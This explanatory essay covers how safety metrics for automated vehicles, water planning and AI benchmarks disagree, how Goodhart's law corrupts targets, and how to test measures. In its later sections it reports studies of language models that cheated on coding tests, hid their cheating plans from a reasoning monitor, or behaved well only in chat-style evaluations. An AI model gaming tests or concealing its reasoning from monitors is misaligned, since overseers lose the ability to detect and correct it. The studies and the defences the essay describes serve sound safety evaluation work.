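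Scoring each vehicle separately can miss the harm that several cause together. Suppose a fire engine has two routes to a fire, and a stopped car blocks each one. If each car is tested on an otherwise empty map, neither appears to cause harm, because the other route is still open. A fleet operator needs to check the routes with all its stopped cars on the map at once.

Koopman and Widen propose treating safety as a set of constraints that a system must satisfy, and a low crash risk is only one of them. A car might have to leave the traffic lane whenever a fire engine is nearby with its siren on, even if the car calculates no risk of a collision. It might also have to avoid a street where another robotaxi is already stuck. Rules like these let a car protect the fire engine's options without calculating movements across the whole city, though someone has to think of each rule in advance.

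Stopping the entire fleet prevents new jams but also ends the service. In *From Emergence to Reversibility*, Han and Boyle (2026) propose that a group of agents counts as reversible as long as some authorised intervention can keep the risk of a specified harm below a set limit and useful service above a set minimum. They have not yet tested the idea.

Stumpf reports in *'Public Trust Is Earned'* that NHTSA wrote to robotaxi operators in July 2026 about a "clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. In the letter, the agency rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases. It plans to meet the developers by the end of the year to hear how they will solve the problem.

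## How should a measure be chosen, and what happens when a system is trained to improve it?

An analyst who wants to know which of two vehicles is safer can choose from dozens of published measures. The choice matters because the measures often give different answers.

### Same cars, different verdicts

In *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance*, Singh, Weng and colleagues (2023) applied 33 metrics, some in several versions, to one of the simplest traffic situations, one car following another on a straight road. They used crash-free recordings of German motorways and 1,366 encounters staged on a test track, 117 of which ended in a collision.

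Some metrics give seconds and others metres or a yes-or-no verdict, so the researchers compared rankings. For each pair of moments, they checked whether two metrics rated the same one as more dangerous. Where both metrics gave yes-or-no verdicts, they compared those directly. On average, two metrics agreed 65% of the time. Yes-or-no verdicts matched in 92% of cases on the test track and 73% on the motorway. For metrics that give a number at every moment, the motorway rankings matched in only 52% of cases, while random rankings would match in 50%. Ties explain some of the disagreement, because a pair counts as a mismatch when one metric ties the two moments and the other ranks them.

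The metrics also disagreed about which of five test cars was the worst, shown here in bold:

| Metric | Car 1 | Car 4 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision rate (× 10⁻⁵) | 0 | 0 | 1.99 | 0.31 | **2.87** |
| Share of moments with a TTC below 3 s | 3.8% | 15.3% | **20.3%** | 5.4% | 16.5% |
| Share of moments that break the UN's lane-keeping rule | 5.7% | 4.4% | **14.2%** | 1.3% | 13.2% |
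| Share of moments unsafe under MPrISM | 0.01% | 0.2% | 1.1% | 0.08% | **1.2%** |
| Estimated chance of leaving the car's "almost safe" set | 0.28% | 0.40% | 0.81% | **1.64%** | 0.55% |

Car 6 ranks best of the five under the UN rule and worst under the metric in the last row. That metric uses each car's own record to estimate a set of situations in which the car almost always stays safe. The result depends on the amount of data, so a car can do badly partly because its record is short.

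The metrics disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about what the drivers will do next. A modified version of TTC assumes that both drivers keep their current acceleration instead of their current speed, and this change alone reduced its agreement with ordinary TTC to 67% on the motorway. A version of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) with a response time of 1.9 seconds classified far more motorway moments as unsafe than most other metrics did. The UN rule, in the form used here, classified every moment above 60 km/h with a car ahead as unsafe, which covers most motorway driving.

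Planners have the same trouble. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, compared 11 ways of scoring how well a plan holds up when nobody knows the future. They scored 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply, 19 rules for releasing water from Lake Como in Italy, and 11 flood plans for an invented river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. The table gives the share of pairs of plans that two metrics ranked the same way:

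| Metrics compared | Adelaide, water supply | Como, flooding | Como, irrigation | Rhine, damage | Rhine, deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average result and average adjusted for variability | 100% | 96% | 95% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst result and average result | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Largest regret and shortfall below the plan's own median | 63% | 97% | 6% | 87% | 89% |

*Regret* is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the future that actually occurs. In the last row, the same two metrics give almost identical rankings for flooding at Lake Como but nearly opposite rankings for irrigation.

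An example with three possible futures shows how this can happen. Plan A delivers 50% of the water that farmers need in every future. Plan B delivers 90%, 80% or 60%, depending on the future. Plan B is always better, so its regret is zero, while plan A's largest regret is 40 percentage points. But plan A never falls below its own median, and plan B can fall 20 points below its median of 80%. The shortfall metric therefore ranks plan A higher, even though it delivers less water in every future, because the metric measures how steady the supply is rather than how large it is.

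McPhail and colleagues trace such disagreements to three choices: whether to use raw results or regret, which futures to include, and how to combine the results into one number. The last choice mattered most. The disagreements also depend on the plans being compared. In Adelaide, many plans failed completely in the worst future, so a metric based only on that future ranked them as equal.

### Matching the measure to its use

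Westhofen and colleagues propose choosing a metric by elimination, in a *suitability analysis*. The analyst lists the application's requirements in order of importance and records how each available metric performs on them. The analyst then goes through the requirements, starting with the most important, and discards every metric that fails one. If no metric is left, the analyst has to relax a requirement or find more metrics. The order of the requirements affects the result only in this case, because the analyst may have to decide which requirement to relax.

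*Sensitivity* is the share of dangerous situations that a metric flags, and *specificity* is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. The table applies the method to an emergency brake and a regulator's audit. It adapts the requirements that Westhofen and colleagues suggest for monitoring a vehicle as it drives and for arguing that a vehicle is safe. They describe their requirements as expert hypotheses open to debate.

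| Requirement | Emergency brake | Regulator's audit |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A fraction of a second | Days are acceptable |
| Information | What the car's sensors detect | As much as possible |
| Range of situations | Those in which the brake operates | Everything the vehicle may meet, intended or not |
| Scale | Brake or don't brake | One on which "half as dangerous" has a meaning |
| Sensitivity | High | High |
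| Specificity | High enough that drivers leave the system on | False alarms mainly cost staff time |
| Looking ahead | At least as long as the escape takes | Unnecessary if the recording includes the outcome |

Post-encroachment time and the Safety-Threat Indicator are available too late to trigger the brake. Time to collision (TTC) is available soon enough, but a fixed TTC threshold triggers braking too late at high speed and too early at low speed. The last moment to brake accounts for speed and needs little extra computation, so it is the better choice when one car follows another.

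Westhofen and colleagues ask only for medium specificity from a measure used in a running vehicle. That seems too lenient for a system that can brake fully on a motorway with a lorry close behind. A braking system that checks for danger ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. Even if it classifies harmless traffic correctly 99.99% of the time, it gives 3.6 false alarms an hour. Requiring three alarms in a row before braking would remove many of these, but it would delay braking by 0.2 seconds, during which a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 4 metres.

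The audit can use slower measures, but it needs a scale that supports comparisons. Average time to collision (TTC) is unsuitable because a single infinite reading makes the average infinite. The audit could instead use the share of driving time spent violating Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Each RSS check gives only a yes or no, but the shares can be compared as ratios, so 2% is half of 4%. If the fleet has driven far enough, its injury-crash rate meets the audit's requirements more directly than either measure.

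The range of situations a metric must handle often eliminates the most candidates. In a worked example, Westhofen and colleagues looked for metrics that could identify dangerous left turns across oncoming traffic, and narrowed 43 candidates to 14. They eliminated TTC because it works poorly at junctions, and time-to-react along with it.

### Where the numbers are arbitrary

A metric that remains after the elimination still has settings that somebody must choose, such as what counts as a separate option. Suppose a town on a river has two ways out in a flood, a bridge and a ferry. The flood has a 5% chance of closing the bridge and, independently, a 10% chance of stopping the ferry, so the probability that people are trapped is 0.5%. If a planner replaces "leave by the bridge" with ten bus timetables that all use the bridge, the count rises from two options to 11, but the probability of being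 trapped is still 0.5% because closing the bridge rules out all ten.

The inflated count can then seem to justify a harmful decision. If the town cancels the ferry to save money, it still has ten options on paper, five times as many as it started with, but the probability of being trapped rises to 5%, ten times what it was. This way of counting fits an axiom behind Pattanaik and Xu's theorem that lets near-duplicates count in full. It would be better to group options by what makes them fail and count each group once, though this works only for causes of failure that somebody has thought of.

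The limits on which situations to consider are just as arbitrary. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, score a vehicle by the share of all possible scenarios, within set limits, that are dangerous for it, so they don't have to estimate how likely each scenario is. They argue that this score ranks very safe vehicles approximately as crash probabilities would.

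For less safe vehicles, the limits set on the scenarios can determine which one scores as safer. Suppose car A crashes if an obstacle appears less than 10 metres ahead, and car B crashes if it appears less than 5 metres ahead or, because of a sensor error, between 100 and 120 metres ahead. If the scenarios are spread evenly over distances up to 100 metres, car A fails in 10% of them and car B in 5%. If they are spread evenly up to 200 metres, car A fails in 5% and car B in 12.5%.

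In this approach, a scenario in which one car follows another consists of a starting situation and the leading car's speed at each time step, so a scenario with more steps has more chances to end in a crash. If 1% of the possible moves at each step lead to a crash, about 10% of ten-step scenarios and 63% of hundred-step scenarios end in one. A score of 10% is therefore hard to interpret without the number of steps.

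The choice of threshold can also reverse a ranking. A driver who often closes in on other cars but always brakes early may spend 20% of the time below a time to collision (TTC) of 3 seconds and none below 1 second. A driver who rarely closes in but brakes late may spend 5% of the time below 3 seconds and 1% below 1 second. The first driver therefore looks worse than the second at the 3-second threshold but better at the 1-second threshold.

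Errors in the model may change the scores without changing the ranking. Under one of the metrics that Singh and colleagues tested, a moment is unsafe if two cars would collide when both braked to a stop. When they raised the assumed braking from 3.4 to 6 metres per second squared, Car 5's share of unsafe moments fell from 10.9% to 6.5% and Car 1's from 0.4% to 0.04%. The order of all five cars stayed the same. Someone choosing between the cars could accept that error, but a regulator with a limit of 10% would fail Car 5 under the first assumption and pass it under the second.

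### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far has assumed that nobody is trying to score well on the measure. *Goodhart's law*, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens.

In the *regressional* form, picking the best score also favors luck. Suppose a company tests 50 versions of its driving software for an hour each and keeps the one with the fewest near misses. Each result depends on both the software and the traffic it met. If these contribute equally to the variation in results and both follow bell curves, then on average half of the winner's lead over the mean is luck and will vanish in the next test. This happens even when nobody cheats, and longer tests reduce it.

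The *extremal* form appears when a system pushes the measure far beyond its ordinary range. Drivers who keep a high TTC usually leave plenty of room, but a car travelling at 20 metres per second, half a metre behind another at the same speed, has an infinite TTC. If the leader brakes at 8 metres per second squared, the cars touch after about 0.4 seconds, even if the follower reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes equally hard. Almost nobody drives like this, so the measure's failure would not show up in records of human driving.

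The *causal* form comes from changing a symptom without changing its cause. Severe epidemics fill intensive-care wards. If hospitals admit 100 patients a day and keep each for ten days, they need 1,000 beds. If the government orders them to send patients home after eight days, they need only 800. Occupancy falls by a fifth, but just as many people fall ill, and some patients lose care they needed.

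In the *adversarial* form, someone with other aims exploits the measure. Suppose a region must impose restrictions when it reports more than 150 weekly cases per 100,000 people. It actually has 400, and its tests find half of them, so it reports 200. A governor who wants to keep the shops open can cut testing until it finds only a third. The region then reports 133 cases and stays open while the epidemic keeps growing.

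These forms call for different remedies. More data helps against luck but does nothing about a governor who controls the tests.

### What training does to a safety score

Machine learning makes the problem worse, because a training program may try millions of variations and keep the ones that raise the score. This happened on a small scale in the sushi and vase experiments, where an agent trained with a penalty on side effects learned to take a customer's dinner or let a vase break.

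*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) describes a language model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to pass the tests without solving the problems. A second model, the monitor, read its written reasoning and flagged plans to cheat. The researchers then trained the first model with a reward that fell whenever the monitor flagged such a plan. When this training pressure was strong enough, the model kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped writing down its plans. It scored better on the monitor, which had become less useful for catching the remaining cheating.

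Safety training may also improve behaviour only in the kinds of situation it covers. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and had begun to misbehave in other ways. After safety training with chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Anyone who ran only the chat tests would have concluded that the training had solved the problem.

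A benchmark can lose its value even if no single developer trains on it directly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language model benchmarks, points out that when many teams try to improve their scores on the same benchmark, the field gradually selects methods that suit that benchmark. In one example it discusses, models did significantly worse on newly written problems similar to those in GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems, probably because the original problems had entered the training data.

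Training on a proxy can work. Cui and colleagues rewarded a driving controller for keeping its escape routes open, and it prevented many crashes when other cars cut in. We know this because they counted crashes separately from the score they trained on. Judged by the score alone, a controller that raised it without preventing crashes could have looked just as good.

### Defences and what they cost

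The most obvious defence is to use several measures, and it works best when they fail in opposite directions. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which penalise refusing harmless ones. The study compared finished models, so it doesn't show what training on either score would do, but a model that refuses everything can't do well on both. Similarly, a car can pass every collision test by staying parked, so it makes sense to measure its progress as well as its collisions.

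Adding measures helps less if they share a weakness. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks with the same scoring format ranked models more similarly than benchmarks meant to measure the same concept did. Five safety tests scored by the same language model may therefore repeat much of the same judgement. On the motorway recordings, MPrISM and a version of RSS with a response time of 0.12 seconds gave almost identical results because their assumptions are nearly the same, so reporting both adds very little information.

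Independent measures have a different drawback. If a safe car has a 5% chance of failing each of five independent tests by chance, it has a 23% chance of failing at least one. A regulator who requires cars to pass all five will therefore reject many safe ones. If the regulator instead accepts any four passes, developers can ignore one of the tests.

A *hidden audit* uses cases that the developer has never seen. Bean and colleagues recommend keeping some test items back for this purpose. Repeated use makes the audit less effective, even if the regulator announces only pass or fail. If each unsafe version of a program has an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. The regulator can limit attempts or keep writing new cases, which is expensive. Secrecy also makes it harder for a developer to challenge a mistaken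 result.

A third defence is to use the measure as a limit instead of a target. A car could be required to keep its TTC above 4 seconds but gain nothing from raising it further, which removes the reward for pushing the measure to extremes. The car half a metre behind its leader would still pass, because its TTC is infinite. Ruling that out requires a second limit, such as a minimum distance. Systems also tend to settle right at a limit, as the greedy epidemic policy did when it held infections at the cap for months. The limit therefore needs a margin for error, which means slower journeys or empty hospital beds every day.

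### Testing the measure itself

In psychology, *construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Only 53% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed had some evidence of validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Their checklist is for language models, but much of it applies to a measure of remaining options. Five tests would cover most of what can go wrong.

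The first test of a measure uses cases with known answers. Before calculating anything, the designers write down what they want to measure, what they are leaving out, and how the score should change in each case. Listing ten timetables for crossing the same bridge should not change the score. Ice on the road should lower it, and so should a second car that blocks the only other route to a fire. Each case should change only one thing, so that the cause of any change in the score is clear. Desai and colleagues describe a bias test in which a model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym and has to say which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A prejudiced model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on the test correlated more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks.

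Next, the measure has to predict outcomes in data its designers didn't use, as the vehicle measures had to with crash records. It should also predict better than a simpler measure. If speed alone predicts injuries equally well, a complicated count of escape routes adds nothing. The designers should report the result with a margin of error and examine individual failures for a common cause.

In the third test, an analyst changes the assumptions, for example by doubling the horizon, halving the braking force, merging similar options or moving the threshold, and reports how many pairs of plans or vehicles switch order in the ranking. *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2021) sets out such a procedure for environmental planning, which varies the metrics and the sets of futures. If the ranking hardly changes, the planner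 can choose the top plan. Otherwise, the planner has to pick the metric that fits the decision's requirements, such as how much risk is acceptable. Sometimes no plan is clearly the most robust, and it is better to report that than to choose a metric because it produces a clear winner.

Then a separate team, or a search program, should attack the measure by trying to raise the score as far as possible without making anything safer, and people should inspect the highest-scoring results. A search that rewards high TTC would probably find the half-metre gap quickly. It also helps to plot the score against an independent count of harm during training. If the score keeps rising after the harm has stopped falling, further training is only improving the score. An attack that finds no flaw is weaker evidence than one that does, since the system in training may search for much longer than the testers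 did.

The last test continues while the measure is in use, because roads, software and people's incentives change, and a measure that worked last year may no longer work. An operator who checks only the alarms will find false alarms but not missed dangers, so the operator also needs to check a random sample of the cases that the measure rated safe. If inspectors examine 300 of these and find no dangerous ones, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the cases rated safe are dangerous. The operator should decide beforehand how many missed dangers would justify withdrawing the measure, because by the time inspectors find them, people's bonuses or permits may depend on keeping it.
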